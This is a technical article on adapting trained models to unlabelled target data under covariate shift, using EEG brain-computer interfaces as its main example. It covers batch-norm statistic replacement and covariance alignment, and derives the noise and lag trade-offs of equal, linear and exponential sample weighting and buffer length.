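# Online and Offline Adaptation to Unlabelled Data under Covariate Shift: Sample Needs, Sample Weighting and Buffers

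## How a model is adapted by replacing its reference statistics

A machine-learning model is trained on data from one domain, the source, and then used on data from another, the target. When the two differ, the model usually makes more mistakes than it did in testing. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the target domain during use or shortly before, usually without labels for the new data. One of the least compute-intensive methods leaves the model's learned weights unchanged and replaces only its reference statistics, which are the means, variances or covariances used to bring the inputs, or the features computed from them, to a common scale.

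One example is brain-computer interfaces, which turn measurements of brain activity into commands for a machine. A motor-imagery decoder uses electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of voltages from electrodes on the scalp, to predict whether the user is imagining moving their left or right hand. In *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces*, Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang (2025) train a neural network on recordings from many people and then apply it to a new person. In one dataset, they do this for each of 79 people, training on the other 78 each time. The decoder has to make sixteen predictions a second, starting with the new person's first trial.

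A new user's signals differ from the training signals. *Tangent space alignment* (Bleuzé, Mattout and Congedo, 2022) attributes this to electrode placement and electrical contact with the skin, individual brain anatomy and physiology, and brain states that change over time, so that even one person's recordings differ between sessions. The usual remedy is a calibration session with known labels, which healthy users find tedious and patients may find exhausting. Without one, the system has ten recordings after ten trials, but no labels for what the user was imagining.

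### What has to stay the same

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its label, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ for the source and target distributions. There is covariate shift, in the definition that Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, adopt, when

$$p_s(y\mid x)=p_t(y\mid x)\quad\text{but}\quad p_s(x)\neq p_t(x).$$

Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label does not. For example, fog changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog but not its label. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in $p(y)$, the frequency of each class, while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. In the paper's motivating example, an outbreak makes a disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes. Label shift usually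 changes the average input too.

Covariate shift alone is not a reason to re-normalise. Suppose a classifier has a single input, and the correct label is 1 whenever that input exceeds zero. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 3. This is covariate shift, yet the source classifier still labels every target case correctly. Subtracting each domain's mean makes the two distributions identical, but the classifier then gets half of the target cases wrong.

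Suppose instead that the target numbers are larger by 2 because somebody replaced the sensor. Subtracting the mean is now correct. Strictly speaking, this case is not covariate shift, since a reading of 1.5 now has label 0. But the unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases from those inputs, however many we collect.

Re-normalising therefore rests on a stronger assumption. Schneider and colleagues state it for the features $f(x)$ inside a network: if the shift alters only their first and second moments, that is, their means and variances, then the normalised features

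$$\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}_s[f(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_s[f(x)]}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{f(x)-\mathbb{E}_t[f(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{V}_t[f(x)]}}$$

have approximately the same distribution in their respective domains. To this one has to add, as the sensor story shows, that equal normalised values go with equal labels. In other words, location and scale must be a nuisance that says nothing about the class. For blurred or noisy images this is plausible, and Schneider and colleagues put it forward as a hypothesis about where most of the damage lies, without suggesting that it holds exactly.

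The covariate shift assumption is less secure between people. Wimpff and colleagues state that both $P(X)$ and $P(y\mid X)$ differ from one EEG user to the next, so the raw signals don't meet the textbook definition. Adaptation can still work if, as with the replaced sensor, the differences disappear once each person's signals are on a common scale. But someone who performs the mental task in an unusual way, or fails to produce the expected brain rhythm, differs from the training population in a way that no mean or variance captures, so rescaling may not remove the difference.

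### Batch normalisation

A neural network computes its features in layers, each from the output of the layer before. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted a standardising step between layers to speed up training. They aimed to reduce "internal covariate shift", the drift in a layer's inputs during training as the weights in earlier layers change. This differs from the shift between source and target domains, but the step turned out to be useful for both.

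During training the step handles each feature separately. It takes a mini-batch, a small group of training examples, computes the feature's mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over that group, and outputs

$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2+\epsilon}}+\beta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift that let the network undo the normalisation where that helps. Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the trained network's output to depend only on the input, not on the other inputs in the batch, so they froze the statistics at values averaged over the training data. Most software computes these values as a running average during training. Once the statistics are frozen, the step is a fixed linear function.

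Under shift, the frozen values no longer normalise features correctly. Suppose a feature has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the source domain, and a change of camera moves these to 14 and 4. Normalised with the stored values, the feature now has mean $(14-10)/2=2$ and standard deviation $4/2=2$, but the later layers were trained for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the feature has a bell-shaped distribution, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and that the next operation is a rectifier, which sets negative values to zero. The rectifier let through half of the values in the source domain but now lets through 84 per cent, so the later layers receive a pattern of activity that they did not encounter in training.

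*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) proposed the obvious fix, called adaptive batch normalisation. The method passes the target images through the network, computes the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's responses, and uses these in place of the stored values. The weights, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ stay the same. In the example, this returns the feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The procedure needs no labels or gradient steps.

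Replacing the reference statistics rests on the hypothesis that a network's weights hold information about labels, while its normalisation statistics hold information specific to the domain. In support, Li and colleagues report that a linear classifier could use one layer's batch statistics to tell, almost without error, which of two image collections a batch came from. This shows that the statistics reflect the domain, but not that they reflect only the domain. A batch consisting entirely of cats would presumably affect them as well.

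The stored values can be replaced only in part. Schneider and colleagues blend them with the target estimate when target samples are scarce. The online version of Wimpff and colleagues' method moves them a thousandth of the way towards the values of each new window of signal.

### Alignment

Batch normalisation rescales each feature separately and ignores the correlations between features. Ioffe and Szegedy considered also removing the correlations, which is called whitening, but decided against it because it takes a lot of computation and because a mini-batch often has fewer examples than features, in which case the covariance matrix has no inverse. Li and colleagues normalised each feature separately for the same two reasons. Whitening is practical for EEG recordings, which have only a few dozen channels and many time points in every trial. Much of the useful information in EEG is also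 in the correlations, because they encode where on the head the activity is.

Let $X_i$ be the $i$-th trial of one person, a matrix with a row for each channel and a column for each time point. He and Wu (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, take the arithmetic mean of the trial covariance matrices and multiply every trial by its inverse square root:

$$\bar R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_iX_i^{\top},\qquad \tilde X_i=\bar R^{-1/2}X_i.$$

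Euclidean alignment makes the mean covariance of each person's aligned trials equal to the identity matrix, since $\bar R^{-1/2}\bar R\,\bar R^{-1/2}=I$, where $\bar R$ is that person's mean covariance before alignment. The signals of everyone in the training set are aligned in the same way, so the decoder trains only on aligned signals.

A made-up example with two electrodes, one over each side of the motor cortex, shows what this buys. Imagining a left-hand movement weakens the rhythm on the right side of the head, so left-hand trials should show relatively more power at the left electrode. Suppose that one person in the training set produces the covariance matrices

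$$\text{left: }\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{right: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&20\end{pmatrix},$$

and the new user produces

$$\text{left: }\begin{pmatrix}7&4\\4&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{right: }\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\4&7\end{pmatrix}.$$

A simple decoder might classify trials by the ratio of left-electrode to right-electrode variance. For the training person, that ratio is 1.25 in left-hand trials and 0.05 in right-hand trials, so a sensible cut-off is 0.25, midway between them on a logarithmic scale. The new user's ratios are 2.33 and 0.43. Both exceed the cut-off, so the decoder classifies every trial as left-hand.

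Now align. With equally many trials of each kind, the new user's mean covariance and its inverse square root are

$$\bar R=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar R^{-1/2}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The aligned left channel is two thirds of the original left channel minus one third of the right, which removes most of what the two electrodes had in common. The covariance of a left-hand trial becomes $\bar R^{-1/2}\begin{pmatrix}7&4\\4&3\end{pmatrix}\bar R^{-1/2}$, a diagonal matrix with entries 5/3 and 1/3. A right-hand trial gives 1/3 and 5/3. The training person's mean is diagonal with entries 3 and 12, and dividing that person's trial covariances by these entries gives the same two results. For both people, the ratio is now 5 for left-hand trials and 1/5 for right-hand trials, so a cut-off at 1 works equally well for both.

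Even after alignment, each channel still draws mainly on the electrode it came from. Wu (2025), in *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, finds the same diagonal pattern in real transformation matrices for 59 channels, and gives it as one reason the same decoder weights can be used across people after alignment.

Riemannian alignment replaces the arithmetic mean with a geometric one. Zanini, Congedo and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer learning*, centre each person's or session's covariance matrices on a reference matrix of this kind. The distance between two covariance matrices is

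$$\delta(P_1,P_2)=\Big(\sum_r\log^2\lambda_r\Big)^{1/2},$$

where the $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of $P_1^{-1}P_2$, and the Riemannian mean is the matrix with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. No general formula gives it, so software has to search for it step by step. In return it is less sensitive to outliers. With a single channel and two trials of variance 1 and 100, the second perhaps containing a muscle twitch, the arithmetic mean is 50.5 and the geometric mean is 10. In the two-electrode example the Riemannian mean is 0.745 times the arithmetic one for both people, so the choice changes the overall scale of the aligned signals and not the ratios.

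When first published, the two methods also differed in other ways. According to He and Wu, Zanini and colleagues computed the reference from periods of rest and transformed the covariance matrices, whereas He and Wu used all trials and transformed the signals. Wimpff and colleagues later removed these differences by computing either mean from all windows and using it to whiten the signal.

The numbers above were chosen so that whitening solves the whole problem, which it does not do for real people. Any rotation of the whitened channels leaves the mean covariance at the identity, so alignment cannot ensure that two people's patterns point the same way. It also leaves the distances among one person's trials unchanged, and these trials may be widely scattered for one user and bunched together for another. Bleuzé and colleagues describe methods that add a rescaling step for the scatter and a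 rotation for the direction, but the standard rotation matches class means and so needs labels. Wu makes the corresponding point that Euclidean alignment brings the overall distributions together, but not the distributions within each class.

Two further failures follow from the formula. If the new user has so far imagined only left-hand movements, then $\bar R$ is the left-hand covariance, the aligned trials average to the identity, and the contrast that the decoder relies on is lost. Label shift does harm here because alignment removes it as if it were a change in the sensor. If there has been only one trial, its aligned covariance is the identity whatever the user was doing, so a decoder that has to work from the first trial cannot get its reference from that trial alone.

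### What target data there are

How serious these problems are depends on what data from the new domain is available, and when. Wimpff and colleagues distinguish three situations. With labelled calibration data, they fine-tune the network's weights on the new user. With unlabelled calibration data, for instance from movements that the user imagined at will, they compute the reference statistics beforehand and keep them fixed, which is offline adaptation. With no calibration data, they compute the statistics from the stream, using the current window and those before it, which is online adaptation. Batch-norm adaptation and Euclidean alignment work either way. Label alignment, a variant that whitens each class separately, needs labelled target trials, so Wu lists it only as an offline method.

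These distinctions vary between papers. In *Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery* (2026), the prediction for trial $m$ uses the source model and the previous $m-1$ trials, so the current trial is an input to the decoder but not part of the stored history. Image researchers usually process the stream in batches, as Wang, Luo and colleagues do in their survey, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023). Its authors also reset the model to its source state after each domain, and use "continual" for adaptation across successive domains without a reset.

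The term "offline" covers a larger difference. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) adapts an image model offline by updating it on the test set and then predicting that same set. Wimpff and colleagues adapt an EEG model offline on earlier recordings, in one dataset from a different day, and then predict a later session. The image method has the advantage of taking its statistics from the same samples on which the model is scored. The EEG method relies on the statistics of the earlier recordings still holding in the later session. A finding that offline adaptation beats online adaptation, or the reverse, therefore means little unless the reader knows which procedure the experiment used.

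These methods can be source-free, meaning they work without access to the original training data. Wimpff and colleagues avoid using that data to protect the privacy of the people whose brain signals trained the decoder. Wang and colleagues add in *Tent* that a model's owner may withhold the data for commercial reasons, or that the data may be too large to transfer or reprocess. Batch-norm adaptation needs at most the stored means and variances, and alignment needs nothing from the source domain except a decoder trained on aligned signals.

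Most of the evidence on online EEG adaptation comes from replay, also called pseudo-online evaluation. The experimenter feeds a recorded session to the model in its original order, and the model can use only the samples that have arrived so far. Replay reproduces the shortage of data but not the user's reaction to the model's output. In the recordings that Wimpff and colleagues replay, the people who received live feedback saw the output of an older, simpler decoder, and they might have behaved differently with the new one. Wimpff and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study.

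### Neighbouring methods

Many systems do more than replace statistics. *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) describes current practice in EEG as a combination of alignment, re-estimated batch-norm statistics and entropy minimisation. Entropy minimisation updates model weights to make predictions on unlabelled data more confident. The entropy of a prediction is $H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability given to class $c$. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a fifty-fifty prediction and 0.33 for a ninety-ten one. *Tent*, which made this approach popular, re-estimates the normalisation statistics on each batch and then takes a gradient step on only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, which make up less than one per cent of the parameters.

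Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions makes them more confident, but not necessarily more correct. For a single sample, the quickest way to lower it is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimising shared parameters over whole batches, but on one hard shift between two sets of digit images their method still raised the error above that of the unadapted model. *Multi-Feature Riemannian Hypergraph for Online Test-Time Adaptation of Motor Imagery Brain-Computer Interface* mentions extra terms that stop a model from assigning every sample to one class, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), a survey, warns that errors can accumulate as adaptation proceeds. Replacing reference statistics has no such feedback loop, because the model's predictions are not used to estimate them.

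"Weighting" has two meanings in work on covariate shift. Importance weighting gives each labelled source example the weight $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, so that examples resembling the target data count for more, and the model is then fitted again. This suits covariate shift in the strict sense, where the rule linking input to label is unchanged, but it cannot be used in a source-free setting because it requires the stored source data. The other kind, which concerns an adapting decoder, weights the unlabelled samples of the stream by their age.

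Online EEG methods differ in how they weight past samples. Some count all of them equally, others reduce a sample's weight linearly or exponentially with age, and some keep only a buffer of the most recent ones. An average over few samples is noisy, while an average over many may describe a state the user is no longer in. The evidence therefore has to show how many unlabelled samples it takes before the target estimate is better than the source statistics it replaces, and how much each sample should count as it ages.

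## The mathematics of equal, linear and exponential weighting

Averaging schemes for a stream differ in how much a sample counts at each age. Let $x_t$ be the newest sample of a reference statistic, such as the variance of one electrode's signal in the latest trial, and let $x_{t-j}$ be the sample that arrived $j$ steps earlier. The running estimate is

$$\hat\mu_t=\sum_{j\ge 0}w_j\,x_{t-j},\qquad \sum_{j\ge 0} w_j=1,$$

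where $w_j$ is the weight of a sample of age $j$. Euclidean alignment averages covariance matrices in this way, so the formula applies to each entry of the matrix.

Suppose that each sample equals the domain's true value at that moment, $\mu_{t-j}$, plus noise $\varepsilon_{t-j}$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The noise covers everything that differs from one sample to the next, including which hand the user was imagining. The error of the estimate then has two parts:

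$$\hat\mu_t-\mu_t=\sum_j w_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j}+\sum_j w_j\,(\mu_{t-j}-\mu_t).$$

### Noise and lag

If the noise in different samples is independent, the first part has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$. For $n$ equal weights of $1/n$ this is the familiar $\sigma^2/n$. The effective sample size is the number that takes the place of $n$ for any other set of weights:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

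The second part is zero if the domain stays the same. If the true value moves by $d$ with every sample, a sample of age $j$ is out of date by $jd$, and the estimate lags behind by $d$ times the mean age, $A=\sum_j j\,w_j$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}+d^2A^2.$$

A longer memory shrinks the noise term and enlarges the lag term.

Equal weights over a buffer of $b$ samples give $n_{\text{eff}}=b$, and the sample ages, 0 to $b-1$, average $(b-1)/2$. Linear weights are proportional to $b, b-1,\dots,1$. These numbers sum to $b(b+1)/2$, and their squares sum to $b(b+1)(2b+1)/6$. The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second. Exponential weights with rate $a$ are $w_j=a(1-a)^j$, and the geometric series gives $\sum_j w_j^2=a/(2-a)$.

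| Weighting | Effective sample size | Mean age | With $b=32$ or $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $b$ | $(b-1)/2$ | 32 samples, age 15.5 |
| Linear | $\dfrac{3b(b+1)}{2(2b+1)}$ | $(b-1)/3$ | 24.4 samples, age 10.3 |
| Exponential | $(2-a)/a$ | $(1-a)/a$ | 19 samples, age 9 |

The values in the last column come from an EEG study, *Calibration-free online test-time adaptation for electroencephalography motor imagery decoding* (Wimpff, Döbler and Yang, 2023), which kept the latest 32 trials in a buffer and weighted them exponentially with a rate of 0.1. The buffer makes little difference to these weights, because the latest 32 samples would carry $1-0.9^{32}$, or 97 per cent, of the total weight without it. Dropping the other 3 per cent and rescaling leaves 17.7 effective samples with a mean age of 7.9.

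The schemes also differ in what they have to store. *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data* (2026) describes a family of weightings that need only the previous average:

$$\hat\mu_t=(1-\beta_t)\,\hat\mu_{t-1}+\beta_t\,x_t.$$

Setting $\beta_t=1/t$ weights the whole history equally, and $\beta_t=a/(1-(1-a)^t)$ gives exponential weights that sum to one from the first sample. No choice of $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 gives a finite buffer, because each update shrinks old weights but never removes them. A buffer therefore has to store the samples, which takes little memory for a few dozen covariance matrices.

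These formulas do not apply directly to Riemannian alignment, because the Riemannian mean is not a weighted sum of matrices. With a single channel, it is the exponential of the average log variance, so everything above holds for the log variances. With several channels, the same is approximately true of the matrix logarithms if the matrices are close together.

### Constant domains and steady drift

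In a constant domain, only the noise term remains, and weighting all samples equally minimises it. One session in a dataset that Wimpff and colleagues used in 2023 has 288 trials. After that many trials, equal weighting has an effective sample size of 288. Exponential weighting with a rate of 0.1 has an effective sample size of only 19, so its standard error is almost four times as large.

Steady drift reverses the ranking because the mean age of the samples in an unbuffered equal average keeps growing, so the average always lags by about half the distance that the domain has moved since the start. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) shows this effect in a related problem, choosing among model configurations by their scores in past periods. Over 1,000 simulated runs, selection with equal weights moved towards the worst configuration as the record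 grew, because old periods in which that configuration had done well came to dominate. This did not happen with weights that fell by a fifth per period of age. Using only the last period excluded the old data but sometimes picked a poor configuration by chance.

The best weights under steady drift follow from the error formula. At the minimum, it must be impossible to gain by moving a little weight from one age to another, so the derivative with respect to $w_j$ has to be the same at every age that carries weight:

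$$2\sigma^2w_j+2d^2A\,j=\text{constant}.$$

The weights therefore fall along a straight line and, if negative weights are ruled out, stay at zero once they reach it. This is linear weighting, with a buffer length that depends on the drift.

*Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) derives the same shape with a different method. It looks for decisions that perform well under the worst distribution within a given distance of the data, and lets that distance grow with a sample's age. When the distance grows linearly, the best weights in its basic case fall linearly to zero. With other growth rates the weights fall along a curve, but samples past a certain age still get zero weight.

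Linear weights have a small advantage. The table shows that equal and exponential weights both satisfy $n_{\text{eff}}=2A+1$ exactly, so neither is better under steady drift. Linear weights reach about $2.25A$. For a mean age of 9, an equal buffer of 19 and an exponential rate of 0.1 both give an effective sample size of 19, while a linear buffer of 28 gives 21.4, which is one eighth more. If each scheme has its best length, linear weighting lowers the mean squared error by 7 to 8 per cent.

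Negative weights could remove the lag. Fitting a straight line to the last $b$ samples and taking its value at the newest one gives a weighted average with negative weights on roughly the oldest third. This average has no lag under steady drift, but its effective sample size is only about $b/4$, or 8.4 for a buffer of 32. According to *Optimal Boundary Kernels and Weightings for Local Polynomial Regression* (2018), linear weights are again the best choice when fitting such a trend at the edge of the data, at least to leading order. In alignment, a covariance estimate with negative weights can also have negative eigenvalues, in which case it has no real inverse square root for whitening the signal.

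### The best buffer length

For an equal buffer, the mean squared error under steady drift is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b}+\frac{d^2b^2}{4}.$$

Setting the derivative $-\sigma^2/b^2+d^2b/2$ to zero gives

$$b=\left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the domain moves by 0.01 per sample, the best buffer holds $20{,}000^{1/3}$, or about 27, samples. Its mean squared error is 0.054, of which 0.037 is noise and 0.017 is lag. The error rises to 0.089 with a buffer of 54 and to 0.076 with a buffer of 14. An equal average over 200 samples has an error of 0.995, about as bad as using the newest sample alone.

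The length of the buffer matters far more than the shape of the weights. Doubling the length raises the error by 65 per cent here, while using equal or exponential weights instead of linear ones raises it by about 8 per cent.

Because of the cube root, the best length is fairly insensitive to errors in the assumed drift. If the drift is eight times as fast, the best buffer is a quarter as long. A buffer of 32 samples is best when $d=\sigma/128$, a drift of one standard deviation of the noise every 128 samples. Over a session of 288 trials, the domain would shift by more than two standard deviations. In 2023, Wimpff and colleagues described their buffer size as a compromise between performance, memory and the speed of the shift, but did not derive it from a measured drift.

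### Sudden changes and random walks

Domains can also change all at once, for example when an electrode slips. Adaptation then depends on how much weight remains on samples from before the change. After $k$ new samples, their share of the weight is $1-k/b$ in an equal buffer, $(b-k)(b-k+1)/(b(b+1))$ in a linear one and $(1-a)^k$ under exponential weighting. In an unbuffered equal average with $n$ samples from before the change, it is $n/(n+k)$.

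| New samples since the change | Equal, $b=32$ | Linear, $b=32$ | Exponential, $a=0.1$ | Equal over everything, 100 old samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| 16 | 50% | 26% | 19% | 86% |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 76% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | below 0.01% | 50% |

The unbuffered equal average needs 900 new samples to reduce the old samples' share of the weight to a tenth, and that share never reaches zero. Recovery is slower when the change comes later in the session.

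The remaining 3 per cent under exponential weighting can also matter. Suppose a loose electrode produced a variance of 100 until someone fixed it, and the correct value is now 1. After 32 new samples, the exponential estimate is still 4.4, while any 32-sample buffer no longer contains faulty samples. This is a reason to combine exponential weights with a buffer, even though the buffer usually hardly changes the weights.

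The first three schemes in the table differ partly because their mean ages differ. The sum of the old share over all the steps after a change equals the mean age, so schemes with the same lag under steady drift also have the same total error after a jump. They spread that error differently over time. At a mean age of 9, the old share after eight samples is 58 per cent for equal weights, 52 for linear and 43 for exponential. After 19 samples it is 0, 11 and 14 per cent. Exponential weighting corrects most of the error early but leaves a tail, whereas an equal buffer corrects it more slowly at first and then removes it completely.

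Squaring the errors penalises the slow start more than the tail. This is why exponential weighting is best for a random walk, in which the domain makes a small independent jump at every step. Let each jump have variance $q\sigma^2$. Before a new sample arrives, let the estimate's error have variance $P\sigma^2$. The best way to combine the estimate with the sample, whose own noise variance is $\sigma^2$, is to give the sample a weight of

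$$K=\frac{P}{P+1}.$$

This weight is called the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update brings the error variance down to $K\sigma^2$, and the next jump adds $q\sigma^2$. In the steady state these two changes balance, so $P=K+q$. Substituting this into the formula for $K$ gives $K^2+qK-q=0$ and

$$K=\frac{-q+\sqrt{q^2+4q}}{2}.$$

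Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025) point out in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* that repeating this update produces an exponentially weighted average with rate $a=K$. When $q$ is zero, the gain at step $t$ is $1/t$ and the filter becomes the equal average over all the data so far.

The result is old in economics. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* recounts that Milton Friedman used exponential weights to forecast income because they seemed plausible, and that John Muth then worked out in 1960 which process they are optimal for. Lang's (1987) *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts* traces the answer back to Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis. In QuantEcon's worked example, the standard deviation is 1 for the jumps and 5 for the noise, so $q=0.04$ and the gain is 0.181, which corresponds to ten effective samples with a mean age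 of 4.5.

For small $q$ the gain is close to $\sqrt q$, so a gain of 0.1 is best when the domain's random jumps are about a tenth the size of the noise. On a slow random walk, with each scheme at its best length, the mean squared error of a linearly weighted buffer is about 3 per cent higher than that of exponential weighting, and that of an equally weighted buffer is about 15 per cent higher.

The steady-state gain is not the best one at the start of a session. With no prior information, the filter starts close to an equal average and gradually approaches its steady-state gain. At the fifth sample, an equal average gives the newest sample a weight of 0.20, a filter with a steady-state gain of 0.1 gives it 0.21, and normalised exponential weighting gives it 0.24. Donker van Heel and Shephard show that the difference between the best gain and the steady-state gain lasts longest when the domain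 moves slowly.

A fixed rate also assumes that the ratio of jump variance to noise variance is constant. In *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate of events such as nerve impulses, for which this ratio changes. The variance of the counting noise is proportional to the event rate, but they model the variance of the jumps as proportional to its square, so the best gain grows with the square root of the event rate. A fixed rate is easier to defend for EEG power, because the standard deviations of both the sampling noise and the drift plausibly scale with the power.

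### Choosing a window when the drift is unknown

All these recipes need $d$ or $q$, which are unknown when a new user puts on the cap. Donker van Heel and Shephard estimate the rate from the stream by maximum likelihood, which amounts to choosing the rate under which past samples best predicted the next one. This needs no labels, but it needs a stretch of data, and the rate that best predicts the next covariance may not give the best decoder. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows more varied weighting shapes. It models random shifts over time and blends equal weights, extra weight on the newest data and an exponentially decaying part, with the proportions and decay rate chosen by cross-validation.

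Learning theory offers a method with a guarantee. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a sequence of independent samples, each from a distribution of its own, and ask how many recent samples to learn from. Earlier theory assumed a known limit $\Delta$ on the change per step. With the last $r$ samples, the error is then at most of order

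$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}}+r\Delta,$$

where $\nu$ measures the complexity of the family of classifiers. The best window is of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, which is the buffer formula again with $\nu$ in place of the noise variance. The resulting error grows with the cube root of the drift, so halving it takes a drift eight times as slow.

Their algorithm does not use $\Delta$. It starts with a window containing only the newest sample and repeatedly tries to double it. At each step it compares the average over the last $r$ samples with the average over the last $2r$. If the two differ by no more than four times $S(r)$, a bound on the error that noise can cause, it accepts the longer window. Otherwise the distribution must have moved, and the algorithm stops at $r$. It never estimates the drift, which would be impossible with one sample per distribution.

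The comparison needs only unlabelled samples when it is applied to a reference mean. Suppose that the domain jumped 16 samples ago and that $S(r)=\sigma/\sqrt r$. Windows of up to 16 samples contain only new data, so their averages differ only by noise. Half of the 32-sample window is old data, so its average is off by half the jump. The threshold is $4\sigma/\sqrt{16}=\sigma$, so the algorithm will usually stop at 16 if the jump is well above $2\sigma$, and will usually continue to larger windows if the jump is much smaller.

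The error is guaranteed to stay within a constant factor of the bound for the best window in hindsight, apart from a very slowly growing term. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that, in the worst case for binary classification, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. However, their proof allows a factor of 22 on top of a bound that already multiplies the noise term by 21. With constants this large, the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't give a useful limit on its size for a session of a few hundred trials.

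The algorithm does gain an advantage when changes cancel out. If the distribution flips back and forth between nearby states, it changes at every step, but old samples remain informative. A method that relies on the limit $\Delta$ would use a short window and guarantee an error of order $\Delta^{1/3}$. The adaptive method can use the whole history and guarantee an error of order $\Delta$, plus a noise term that vanishes as the history grows. For $\Delta=0.001$ and a long history, the two bounds are about 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

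Two related papers are closer to covariance adaptation. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) chooses one window for a whole matrix of pairwise statistics, and stops growing it when any entry changes by more than a threshold. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) computes the noise bound from the data instead of assuming the worst case, and compares each candidate window with every window already accepted.

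Another approach is to run several memories of different lengths side by side. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation*, for covariate shift in the strict sense and with as little as one unlabelled sample per round. A set of estimators learns on intervals whose lengths are powers of two, and a second algorithm combines them according to how well each has done recently. After 10,000 rounds, only about fourteen estimators need to be active at once. The method re-estimates importance weights as the stream arrives, so it is not source-free, but its solution to the memory problem would carry over to source-free methods.

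The average excess error from the online part is of order $(V_T/T)^{1/3}$, where $V_T$ is the total change in the input distribution over $T$ rounds. This is again the cube root of the drift per step, and it falls to $T^{-1/2}$ when the domain is nearly constant. In a simulation where the domain switched at regular intervals, the combining algorithm gave the most weight to the estimator whose interval matched the time between switches. An estimator that used the whole history performed poorly after each switch.

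Using the whole history was sometimes more accurate than combining estimators. On a breast cancer dataset with a slow, linear shift, Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 3.6 per cent with all past data and 4.6 per cent with the combined estimators. When the domain flipped at random, the error was 5.3 per cent with all past data and 3.9 per cent with the combined estimators. Like a short buffer, the more flexible method loses some accuracy when the domain changes little.

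Despite these guarantees, *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, from November 2026, still lists choosing the exponential decay rate without knowing the drift as an open problem.

### Overlapping windows

The effective sample size formula assumes that the noise in one sample is independent of the noise in every other. Without independence the variance of the estimate is

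$$\sigma^2\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\rho_{|i-j|},$$

where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. Real-time EEG decoding violates the assumption badly. In their 2025 study, Wimpff and colleagues cut the signal into one-second windows and start a new one sixteen times a second, so that neighbouring windows share 93.75 per cent of their data. A trial of 4.75 seconds yields 61 windows.

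If fluctuations in signal power are independent from one moment to the next, the correlation between two windows $k$ steps apart is the fraction of the signal they share, $1-k/16$. Under the formula with equal weights, the 61 windows then carry as much information as 4.2 independent ones. In a long unbroken stream, every sixteen overlapping windows carry as much information as one independent window. The rate of 0.001 that Wimpff and colleagues use for batch-norm statistics therefore has an effective sample size of about 125 windows, rather than the nominal 1,999.

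Overlap does not change the mean age, so correcting only for the larger number of samples makes the buffer too short. With sixteen windows a second instead of one, the drift per window is a sixteenth as large, and the cube-root formula gives $16^{2/3}$, or 6.3, times as many windows, which cover only 40 per cent of the original time. Multiplying the noise variance by 16 as well, to account for the correlation, gives sixteen times as many windows and the same number of seconds.

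Even 4.2 is too high for some of the noise. All the windows of a trial come from the same imagined movement, so 61 windows of left-hand imagery give no information about how the average would look with right-hand trials included. This part of the variance depends only on the number of trials.

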